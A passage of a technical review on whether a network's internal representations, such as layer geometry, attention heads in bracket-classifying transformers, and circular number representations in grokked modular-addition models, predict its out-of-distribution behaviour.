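Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled OOD images, so their method still needs some examples of the shift. When they also trained the classifiers on such images, the two layers of the Waterbirds network scored 94.0% and 93.9%. So the later layer still contained the information about the birds, but a classifier trained on the original data did not learn to use it properly. On coloured digits, by contrast, the best earlier layer of a ResNet was 16.8 points ahead even with plenty of OOD examples. For renditions of ImageNet classes, the advantage was only about a third of a point.

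To see why earlier layers did better, Uselis and Oh measured how far each layer separates test images from training images of the same group:

sensitivity = |1 − (average squared distance from training to test images) / (average squared distance between training images)|

If the training images of blond men have an average squared distance of 10 from one another and 14 from the test images of blond men, the sensitivity is 0.4. For rare groups, sensitivity was highest in the layer just before the output. Sensitivity can rise because the test images have moved away or because the training images have moved closer together. The second is plausible if the network has memorised its few blond men, and Uselis and Oh suspect this kind of memorisation.

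*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pretrained vision transformers. The gap between the pretraining data and the new data made the final layers less useful, but affected intermediate layers less.

### How to measure a compressed class

Late in training, a network's representations of all the images in a class tend to draw together, until a cow in a field and a cow in a barn produce almost the same activity. Researchers call this neural collapse. It amounts to invariance to everything that varies within a class, while the distances between classes keep selectivity high. One measure of it is

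NC1 = (1/P) × trace(W B⁺)

where P is the number of classes, W describes the variation within classes, B describes the variation between class averages, and B⁺ is an approximate inverse of B. If each representation were a single number, NC1 would be the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, divided again by P. With two classes, a variance of 4 within them and 16 between them gives 0.125. If further training reduces the variance within classes to 0.16, NC1 falls to 0.005.

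Chou and colleagues use a more detailed description. They treat the representations of one class as a cloud of points and fill it in to make a solid shape, which they call an object manifold. To measure how easily a linear classifier can separate two manifolds, they project both onto randomly chosen subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical number N is the smallest number of dimensions at which the manifolds remain separable at least half the time. A low N means that they are easy to separate. It depends on three properties:

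N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

Here D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a class varies. R is the effective radius, the spread of a class relative to its centre's distance from the origin. Ψ is the effective utility, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate. All three give more weight to the points that matter most to a linear classifier, usually those near the boundary between classes.

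If two classes have D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is 20/1.8, or 11.1. Halving the dimension reduces N to 5.6, and halving the radius instead reduces it to 4.4. Either kind of compression makes the classes easier to separate if utility stays the same.

The participation ratio is a simpler measure of dimension. It equals the square of the sum of a class's variances along its main directions, divided by the sum of the squares of those variances. Four directions with a variance of 4 each give 256/64, or 4. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 256/172, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

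### Ten familiar classes and a hundred new ones

Chou and colleagues trained five kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the learning rate, the optimiser, the random seed and the penalty on large weights. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on the test images. The researchers then froze the networks and trained new output layers to distinguish the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10.

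Networks with higher effective dimension and utility on the original ten classes did better on the new ones. The pattern also held for ImageNet classes and for networks of different depths, and the researchers could detect it from the training images alone. All the networks had learned from the same photographs, so differences in data coverage cannot explain why some transferred better. The result is therefore better evidence for the structure account than a comparison between networks trained on different data.

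Surprisingly, a low dimension can hurt performance on the hundred new classes even though it makes the ten original classes easier to separate. Higher utility, by contrast, goes with both easier separation of the original classes and better transfer to new ones.

The participation ratio also predicted transfer well, but NC1 did so less consistently. This may be because NC1 counts only variation along directions that separate the class averages. Ten classes have at most nine such directions, and the features that distinguish new classes may lie along other directions.

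Untrained networks have very high-dimensional representations but generalise badly, so the rule favouring high dimension applies only to networks with similar ID accuracy. Earlier studies differ on how harmful compression is. Chou and colleagues cite Galanti and colleagues (2022), who found that neural collapse can extend to new classes if a network has trained on enough classes with many examples of each. They also cite Zhu and colleagues (2023), who improved OOD performance by encouraging features to be diverse and uncorrelated. This intervention is closer to causal evidence than the comparison of CIFAR-10 networks, which shows only a correlation.

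### Two sets of weights for 20 architectures

Chou and colleagues tested their markers on networks they had not trained, using weights from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures, and the second set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers predicted that one set would transfer better if its effective dimension and utility were both higher by more than the measurement error. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then trained new output layers for nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, skin lesions and wild species.

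The geometry correctly predicted the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues write that they made predictions for 15 architectures, but their table lists 14, which matches the 126 comparisons at nine datasets per architecture. The second set had the lower dimension in 13 of the 14 architectures.

They report that ID accuracy was right only 37% of the time. This figure matches 67 of 180 comparisons, so it appears to include all 20 architectures. On the same 126 comparisons, ID accuracy would have been right about 40 times, or 32%, so geometry's advantage is even larger.

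However, always choosing the first set of weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers beat this rule only because of WideResNet-50, where they correctly favoured the second set on eight of nine datasets. Eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet, so the comparisons are far from independent. Most of the result could come from a single difference between the two training recipes. The second sets often used stronger augmentation or label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class. Such changes could lower both the dimension and the accuracy on new tasks without one causing the other.

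Two examples show how much the effect of compression can vary.

| | Effective dimension | ImageNet | Flowers | Cars | Aircraft | Wild species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y 1.6GF, first set | 11.1 | 78.0% | 87.5% | 53.9% | 42.8% | 40.3% |
| RegNet-Y 1.6GF, second set | 8.6 | 80.9% | 79.5% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 31.9% |
| ViT-H, first set | 9.9 | 85.7% | 99.6% | 85.5% | 46.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-H, second set | 8.3 | 88.6% | 99.6% | 88.9% | 55.2% | 69.8% |

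In the RegNet, the more compressed version did much worse on every new task shown. In ViT-H, the largest of the three vision transformers tested, the more compressed version did as well or better on all four. The prediction was right on seven of nine datasets for ViT-B, the smallest transformer, four for ViT-L, the next largest, and only one for ViT-H.

Developers produced the two sets of weights differently for the vision transformers than for the other architectures. For the first set, they trained only a new output layer on ImageNet, and for the second, they fine-tuned the whole network. Two large networks are too few to show whether the markers fail for large models in general or only after this kind of fine-tuning.

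Predictions from other geometric markers, alone or in pairs, were correct 62% to 76% of the time, so the evidence does not favour these two. The disadvantage of compressed features also faded when Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars. Both sets of weights ended at a similar accuracy, though networks starting from the first set sometimes learned faster early on.

### Why the kind of shift matters

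Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the same ten classes, with the original output layers. ID accuracy was the best predictor here, but it was not reliable for every corruption. The geometric patterns differed across corruptions, and the link between compression and poor accuracy did not hold for these images.

Discarding the same detail can help with familiar classes and hurt with new ones. Suppose a network represents each animal with two numbers. The first is 3 for cows and 0 for camels, and the second is 2 for a patched coat and 0 for a plain one. Patched coats are a sign of a cow in the training data, so the network classifies an animal as a cow when the first number plus half the second exceeds 2.

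The network gives a sharp photograph of a plain cow a score of 3 and classifies it correctly. If blur lowers the second number by 3, the score drops to 1.5 and the network misclassifies the photograph as a camel. A network that had discarded the second number would still give the blurred photograph a score of 3 and classify it correctly.

Suppose the new task is to tell a patched breed of cow from a plain one. The first network represents them as (3, 2) and (3, 0), so a new output layer can easily separate them. The second represents both as 3, so no output layer could do better than chance. In Achille and Soatto's terms, the coat is a nuisance in the original task and the label in the new one. If a network had only shrunk the second number, a new output layer could compensate with a larger weight, unless other variation obscured the difference.

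The example also explains why the results on new classes do not contradict the correlation Deng and colleagues found between invariance and accuracy in 150 models. The classes stayed the same in their tests, so the models did not need details that distinguish one kind of cow from another.

### Other diagnostics from 2026

Two other diagnostics concern shifts in which the classes stay the same. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, build a graph for each class, linking two images if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in the representation. They compute two properties of each graph.

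The first, which they call torsion, is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links. Three images joined in a chain by equal links have non-zero eigenvalues of 1 and 2, which gives a torsion of 0.69. Closing the chain into a triangle changes both eigenvalues to 1.5 and raises the torsion to 0.81. Low torsion therefore tends to indicate a simpler graph. The second property is the average curvature of the links:

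curvature = 1 − (cost of moving one image's neighbourhood onto the other's) / (distance between the two images)

It is high when linked images have overlapping neighbourhoods.

Hazratian and Zia saved copies of a ResNet-18 throughout its training on CIFAR-10 and compared these properties with accuracy on shifted images of the same classes. Accuracy tended to be higher when torsion was lower (rank correlation −0.88) and when curvature was higher (0.68). The correlations disappeared or reversed when the researchers shuffled the labels or rewired the graphs, so they depend on how the network arranges its classes. But accuracy correlated more strongly with two simpler properties, the length of the representation vectors (−0.91) and anisotropy, or how unevenly the representations spread over different directions (0.93).

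All these copies came from successive stages of training, so both geometry and accuracy may simply reflect how long the network had trained. The copy with the lowest torsion was the last one, from epoch 199, and it was also the most accurate, at 89.8%. Always keeping the last copy would therefore have worked as well as selecting by torsion. Selecting by curvature alone gave the copy from epoch 60, which had an accuracy of 71.3%.

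A second version of the test used corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet, whose classes do not match those of CIFAR-10. This time, selecting by torsion picked the copy from epoch 20. According to the paper, both tests selected from the same saved copies using only measurements on CIFAR-10 images, so they should have picked the same one. The selections must have differed in some other way, which makes the second test hard to interpret.

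The other diagnostic is the circuit alignment score of Banerjee and colleagues. It correlated better with OOD accuracy than the activation measure already mentioned and two others, whose rank correlations were only 0.23 and 0.14. They prove that no measure based only on activations can distinguish two networks that produce the same activations through different computations. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. The measures of Chou and colleagues use only activations and still predicted transfer.

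The two diagnostics broadly agree, since both favour networks that treat images of the same class consistently, whereas Chou and colleagues favour networks that preserve variation within a class. These criteria are compatible because the first two studies mainly test familiar classes and the third tests new ones. They would still lead to different choices, so a developer has to know what kind of shift to expect before choosing a diagnostic.

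The studies also differ in how much an internal measure adds to ID accuracy as a predictor of OOD accuracy. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced circuit measures for vision transformers, intended to help developers choose a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards. In 12 tests with the four styles of PACS, the best measure for choosing a model had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.88 for ID accuracy. ID accuracy was so informative partly because it varied widely between models, from an average of 48% without pretraining to 97% with pretraining on a large version of ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, all networks scored within seven points of one another, which left more for an internal measure to explain.

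*Inside-Out* also includes RankMe, a common estimate of how many dimensions the representations occupy. Its correlation with OOD accuracy was positive in nine of the 12 tests and negative in the three where the unfamiliar images were sketches. So even with the same classes and the same pool of models, higher dimension can correlate with better or worse accuracy depending on the shift.

Diagnostics that use only ID images give each network the same score whatever the new task. But for ViT-L, the first set of weights was better on four datasets and the second on five, so no single score per network could have ranked them correctly on all nine. *Neural Coherence* (Guiroy, Richter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using as few as five unlabelled images from the new task. The method tracks a network's activations on these images and on the original ones during training, and stops when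 the two begin to change in opposite directions. In tests on food, plants and other species, this led to better choices than validation on the original data. However, the developer needs examples of the shift in advance and has to repeat the comparison for each new task.

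## Classifying brackets: internal patterns that predict a rule without producing it

The image experiments leave some doubt about which rule a classifier follows, because nobody can write down a complete rule for recognising a lion. Strings of brackets are simple enough to remove most of that doubt. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify such strings when the training data left the rule ambiguous. They could predict OOD behaviour by observing the networks, without intervening on them. In an expanded version of the study, the researchers trained 270 transformers, then disabled the attention patterns that had predicted a network's rule to test whether those patterns also produced it.

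### Equal counts or proper nesting

The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nested rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one, as in a correctly written formula. The depth at each position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. A nested string ends at depth 0 and never goes below 0.

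| String | Depth after each bracket | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Training |
|)()) | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | Reject | Reject | Training |
|)(() | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | Accept | Reject | OOD test |

The last string has three opening and three closing brackets, but its third bracket is a closing bracket with no unmatched opening bracket before it, so the depth drops to −1.

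Half of the training strings were properly nested, and the other half were random strings with unequal counts. The two rules therefore agree on every training string, so ID accuracy cannot distinguish them. Each string had between 2 and 40 brackets, and each network made five passes over the same 200,000 strings.

For the OOD test, the researchers used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting. They scored answers by the nested rule, so the correct answer was always to reject. A network that follows the nested rule scores 100%, and one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0%. This scoring is only a convention, since nothing in the training data makes one rule more correct than the other.

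### What the networks learned

The networks had one, two or three layers, 90 of each, and at most about 153,000 parameters. The researchers also varied the number of attention heads, the initial weights, the order of the training strings and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All reached at least 99% ID accuracy, but their OOD accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%.

| Layers | Networks scoring 0% OOD | Networks scoring at least 90% OOD |
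|---|---|---|
| One | 61 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 15 |
| Three | 5 | 13 |

Only three networks rejected every OOD string. Many of the others rejected only some, especially those with three layers. The number of attention heads made no significant difference, but changing only the random initial weights, or only the random order of the training strings, could shift OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

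A simple construction suggests why one layer was never enough for nesting. Give each opening bracket a value of 1 and each closing bracket a value of −1, and let a layer average the values up to each position. For ())(() the averages are 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. The last average is 0, so one layer is enough to check that the counts are equal. The nesting fails at the third bracket, where the average is negative. Detecting this at the end of the string takes another layer, because the final position has to use a result that the network calculated at an earlier one.

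Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed neither rule OOD. They accepted nearly every string that began with an opening bracket and rejected nearly every string that began with a closing one. In training, this first-symbol heuristic would have been right on all the nested strings and half of the others, or 75% overall. Since these networks scored at least 99% on ID strings, they must have used another procedure there that lost its influence OOD.

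A short calculation explains why the heuristic scores about 55% on the OOD strings. Among strings of 20 brackets with equal counts, one in 11 is properly nested. Of every 22 such strings, 11 begin with a closing bracket and 11 with an opening one. Two of those that begin with an opening bracket are nested, so they do not belong in the OOD test. The heuristic correctly rejects the 11 of the remaining 20 that begin with a closing bracket.

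All 18 networks had trained without weight decay. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned the equal-count rule. Many one-layer networks seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase early in training, so the researchers suggest that the first-symbol heuristic is left over from this phase and that weight decay removes it. Two-layer networks reached high OOD accuracy more reliably with weight decay, and at the strongest setting all of them tended towards the nested rule. Networks that learned the nested rule often did so long after their ID accuracy had levelled off.

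The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory as it goes. Every LSTM scored above 60% OOD. The training strings were the same, so the difference must come from the networks and how they learn. The coverage account cannot explain this difference if coverage depends only on the data.

### Predicting the rule from familiar strings

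A transformer gives its answer at a marker that follows the last bracket. There, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier positions, which determine how much it draws on each of them. The researchers looked for heads whose weights depended on depth. They call a position a violation if the depth there is below 0, and they found two types of depth-tracking head:

- **Violation-detecting heads** give more weight to violations than to other positions.
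- **Sign-matching heads** favour violations if the string ends below depth 0, and favour the other positions if it does not.

To qualify, a head had to follow its pattern on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions. On some strings, the two types are indistinguishable.

| String | Depths | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
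|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Third and fourth brackets | Third and fourth brackets |
|)((( | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Third bracket | All the others |
|)(() | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | Third bracket | All the others |

Networks with a depth-tracking head of either type on ID strings were more likely to follow the nested rule OOD. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one such head had an OOD accuracy above 50%. Of all the networks that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head. The other 32% had apparently learned to reject badly nested strings without a detectable one. No network had a depth-tracking head in its first layer, which fits the construction above, because a head can only track depth after an earlier layer has calculated it.

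A network's settings could influence both its heads and its rule. To check this, the researchers fitted predictors on some networks and tested them on others. One predictor used the heads, a second used general statistics of the attention weights on ID strings, and a third used only the number of layers, the width and the weight decay. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so random guessing would score 0.5.

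| Information used | Tested on randomly chosen networks | Tested on a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Depth-tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

When the predictors had already seen similar networks, the training settings were the best guide, and there was little need to look inside the networks. The test guaranteed that the settings would fail on new combinations, because all the networks in each new group had the same depth and weight decay. Width was the only setting that varied, and it hardly mattered. The heads' score of 0.73 on these groups is more informative, because it shows that they could distinguish networks with the same depth, weight decay and training data.

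The researchers repeated the analysis on 79 larger networks, trained with Qin and colleagues' procedure to turn statements into questions. Each network had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. This time the researchers looked in the first three layers for an attention head that put more than 0.2 of its weight on the main clause's auxiliary (the "does" in "my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait") just before the network produced the question.

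Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those followed the grammatical rule OOD. That is only about nine percentage points above the base rate, since the published precision and recall imply that about 53 of the 79 networks (67%) followed the rule. The absence of the head was more informative, because only about 8 of the 20 networks without it followed the rule.

### Flattening the attention

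If the depth-tracking heads carry out the nested rule, disabling them should make networks worse at applying it. The researchers flattened the attention so that every head gave equal weight to all the positions it could attend to. This removes any preference for violations but leaves the rest of the network unchanged. A flattened network can still apply the nested rule in principle, because the running averages in the construction above need only equal weights.

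Flattening the heads' attention patterns lowered OOD accuracy in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help apply the rule. In networks with sign-matching heads, flattening raised OOD accuracy, meaning that the networks followed the nested rule more consistently, even though sign-matching heads were just as closely associated with nesting.

One possible explanation is that the OOD strings all end at depth 0, so a sign-matching head puts more weight on the positions that give no reason to reject the string. If such a head gives the third bracket of `())(()` only 4% of its weight, flattening raises this to about 17%, counting only the six brackets, and the rest of the network receives more information about the violation. The researchers do not settle on an explanation. They doubt that sign-matching heads are left over from early training, because weight decay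 makes them more common. They suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Flattening reduced accuracy on ID strings by only 0.6% on average, so the ablation had not simply damaged the networks. Across networks, the change in ID accuracy correlated only weakly (0.24) with the change in OOD accuracy. The researchers suspect that networks contain backup components that can replace a disabled head on familiar strings but are less reliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, a researcher who ablates a component and sees no change in ID accuracy has learned little about its importance after a shift.

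A head's role can also change. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on ID strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings. Lee and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a hypothetical translation model whose training data contain only male doctors. A neuron in that model may respond to doctors or to men, and we cannot tell which from the training data. Likewise, a description of a head in a bracket network may fit every training string but fail on a new one.

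One reason for caution about the sign-matching result is that the researchers flattened all the heads in a network at once, so the change in accuracy may not come from the sign-matching head. They did this to treat every network equally, since some had no depth-tracking heads and others had several. Flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, but their plot of this test shows only the head with the largest effect in each network, which is a second reason for caution. Replacing each head's weights with its average pattern gave similar results.

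The other reason is that the improvement appeared when they classified heads by their behaviour on OOD strings, whereas a forecast has to use ID strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ID strings instead, flattening tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. The heads whose patterns predicted nesting in advance therefore only partly overlapped with the heads whose patterns suppressed it. Heads that change their role presumably account for part of the difference.

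The question-forming networks provide a simpler example of prediction without causation, because the researchers identified the heads entirely from ID sentences. Flattening those heads changed OOD accuracy by −0.7 percentage points on average, and replacing their weights with an average pattern changed it by +0.2 points. Neither change was statistically significant. The heads predicted the rule moderately well but apparently did not help produce it, although backup components could have hidden their contribution.

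### Reading heads as traces

In the philosophy of science, instrumentalism is the view that a theory is a tool for prediction and need not describe what produces the observations. Realism holds that a successful theory does describe it, at least approximately. The researchers call their position instrumentalist. They attribute a rule to the network as a whole and treat the heads as traces from which to infer it. This inference can be useful whether or not the heads help to carry out the rule.

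Everyday predictions often rely on signs that don't cause the predicted event. Sandbags on doorsteps are a good sign that a street is about to flood, although removing them would make the flooding worse. The rising river causes both the sandbags and the flood.

In the bracket networks, the common cause could be the calculation of depth. A network has to represent depth before any head can track it, and it also needs depth to apply the nested rule. A sign-matching head would then be good evidence that the network calculates depth, even if the head itself interferes with applying the rule. This reading is compatible with the structure account, but it places the important structure in the earlier calculation rather than in the heads.

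The ablations do not test this interpretation, because flattening attention does not target the representation of depth. A more direct experiment would change that representation at one position. If a network rejects )(() because it represents the depth at the third bracket as −1, replacing that value with 1 should make it accept the string. The same change should make no difference in a network that follows the equal-count rule. If the experiment worked, it would identify a cause of the networks' OOD behaviour, and the heads would be a convenient sign that this cause is present.

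### Whether the prediction would hold for other networks

Realists object that a sign can stop predicting an outcome when its connection to the cause changes. Sandbags outside a builders' merchant, for example, do not predict a flood. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the related view that researchers should judge work on network internals by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. It argues that such success supports a broader conclusion only if the evidence rules out other internal explanations that would fit the same cases but fail on new ones.

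They distinguish claims about correlations, claims about the effects of interventions, and counterfactual claims, which need the strongest evidence. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, for instance that this network would have accepted this string if one attention head had behaved differently. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported.

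The bracket researchers mostly avoid that mistake, since they claim only a correlation and say the interventions do not support a simple causal link. Their work would still fall outside some definitions of the field. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restricts mechanistic interpretability to falsifiable explanations that trace a causal process from beginning to end and refer to things that exist in the network. By this definition, a head that predicts a rule without helping to produce it does not explain the behaviour.

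The bracket prediction fails for LSTMs, which have no attention heads. If the absence of depth-tracking heads were a sign of the equal-count rule in every architecture, no LSTM would follow the nested rule, yet all of them scored above 60%. This does not refute the researchers, who make no such claim about LSTMs, but it shows that the sign depends on the architecture in a way that the rule does not.

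Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, found that such signs can fail badly even without a change of architecture. They tested 24 measures proposed for predicting the gap between a network's training and test accuracy, using thousands of training runs on two image datasets. The runs varied in network width, depth, learning rate and amount of training data. Some measures predicted the gap well on average, but every measure had at least one change of settings for which it always mispredicted whether the gap would grow or shrink.

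Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a measure by its worst setting instead of its average. Suppose a measure is right 95% of the time in nine settings and never right in the tenth. It would average about 86% but mislead anyone working in the tenth. The bracket predictors' scores of 0.73 and 0.75 for new settings are averages over only six combinations, so they could hide one where the heads are of little use. The depth and weight decay values in those combinations had also appeared separately in the data used to fit the predictors, so the test covers new combinations of familiar values better than networks of an unfamiliar size.

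If a predictor has to work after every possible change to the things it relies on, the best one uses the true causal relationship. Dziugaite and colleagues do not require this much robustness, because it would exclude measures that are useful over a wide but limited range. They give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. The size of its weights after training can help to predict its error, since small weights indicate a wide gap. But doubling all the weights afterwards would leave every answer unchanged, so weight size does not cause the error. It helps to predict error only when the usual training procedure has set the weights.

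The same limit could apply to depth-tracking heads. They may reliably indicate which rule a transformer has learned when it is trained in the usual way, but may stop doing so if a developer trains networks to have such heads or to avoid them. Researchers could test this by penalising sign-matching attention during training. If the networks still learned the nesting rule, the absence of these heads would no longer indicate a different rule.

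Internal signs that seem just as plausible can also mislead in larger language models. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) studied 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from a model's activations, then tested whether the model gave correct sentences a higher probability than similar incorrect ones. If the probes measure a model's grammatical ability, models with higher probe scores should do better on the test. But scores from one standard probe explained only about 5% of the variation in test results between models, a relation that was not statistically significant, and scores from another explained none of it.

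Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in the test, the agreement of words such as "himself" with the nouns they refer to, was significantly related to any of the probe scores. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even this result, because a control probe that recovered word meanings instead of grammar could also predict scores on one of the grammatical tests. They also checked, for individual sentences, whether the probe found the link that mattered most, such as the one between a subject and its verb, and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. The two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time.

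This does not directly test the bracket result, because the probes measured what information the activations contained, not where attention went. The 32 models also differed in design and training. The bracket networks were closely matched and the researchers knew which rules to expect, which makes a prediction from internal patterns more likely to succeed. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) had neither advantage, because it studied unexpected behaviour that language models had shown in realistic use. AI agents were asked to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and those with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. Internal predictors have worked on some language-model tasks, but *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang,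 Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that the most robust predictors on those tasks were features with a distinctive causal role.

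## Addition and repetition: rules that hold only within the training range

The bracket experiments showed which rule a network followed, but not how it computed its answers. For modular addition, researchers have reconstructed nearly the whole calculation. Here, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed value called the modulus, like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

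### Grokking and addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had described this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

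The trained network places the numbers on a circle. In the simplest version they are evenly spaced, 3.19 degrees apart, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. The two angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. A full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this method with adding lengths along a straight line, as on a slide rule.

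The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two trigonometric identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The cosine and sine are 0.75 and −0.66 for 100, and −0.94 and 0.35 for 50. The identities give −0.47 and 0.88, which are the cosine and sine of 117.9 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of that answer. The correct answer, 37, scores 1, but 38 scores 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. Using several circles with different spacings reduces this risk. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied had five. Neighbouring numbers on these circles are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart, where each step is 3.19 degrees. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 38 scores about −2.

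Ablation confirmed that the network relies on these circles. Removing the ten directions that carry the five pairs of cosines and sines raised the network's loss (the error measure used in training) to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for guessing evenly among 113 answers. Removing everything else from the outputs reduced the loss by 70%. The circles therefore produce the behaviour they predict, unlike the depth-tracking heads in the bracket networks.

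Nanda and colleagues also measured how much the network relied on the circles at each stage of training. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. The circles developed over the next 8,000, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok.

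A network can therefore contain much of the right structure before it generalises. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which networks trained with many wrong labels reached only 0.40% accuracy. Idealised networks built from the angles extracted from their weights reached 95.8%. The structure account therefore has to require that the right structure controls the output, not only that it is present.

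Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, found similar changes in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Its representations of the numbers changed from a disordered cloud to a ring, and by the end of training, skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect. They conclude that simplification drives grokking, although measurements taken during training mainly show that the two happen together.

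### New pairs of familiar numbers

Nanda and colleagues tested the network on every pair they had left out of training. They had chosen the training pairs at random from the same table, so this was an ID test. Each number appeared in about 34 training pairs as the first number and 34 as the second, so the network had many examples from which to learn that number's position on the circles. The result shows that the network did more than memorise pairs, but not that its method extends to new numbers.

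If the researchers had left 50 out of every training pair, the network would have no way to learn its angle. The network stores a separate embedding, a list of 128 values, for each number, and nothing in the input indicates that 50 comes between 49 and 51. No training example would adjust the embedding of 50, and weight decay would shrink it towards zero. The network could add angles perfectly but have no angle for 50. A researcher could probably repair the embedding by writing in the right cosines and sines by hand, since the rest of the calculation would still work.

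*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that researchers have also found circular representations in larger, general-purpose language models doing ordinary addition.

Writing numbers as digits avoids the problem of untrained embeddings, because a longer number contains only digits that appeared in training, but some of them are now in positions that did not. *It Ain't That Bad* (2023) found that transformers tested on longer numbers than they had trained on seemed to ignore the thousands digit. They would treat 1,234 + 2,345 as 234 + 345 and answer 579.

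For some moduli, ignoring leading digits doesn't change the answer. With a modulus of 100, only the last two digits affect it. With a modulus of 113, ignoring a 1 in the thousands place changes the answer, because dividing 1,000 by 113 leaves a remainder of 96. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) proves that, with unlimited training, a transformer generalises perfectly to longer numbers if the modulus divides a suitable power of ten. For other moduli within the training range, a transformer that numbers positions in the ordinary way generalises to shorter numbers but has difficulty with longer ones. Perfect OOD accuracy on longer numbers may therefore mean only that the extra digits didn't affect the answer.

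### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method of adding angles the clock algorithm. It also describes the pizza algorithm, which likewise places numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between the two being added.

On a 12-hour clock face, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies at 60 degrees, and doubling this gives 120 degrees, the position of 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies at 240 degrees, which doubles to 480 degrees. That is a full turn plus 120 degrees, so the answer is again 4. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the areas closest to each line look like two opposite slices of pizza.

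The two algorithms give a possible answer these scores:

clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

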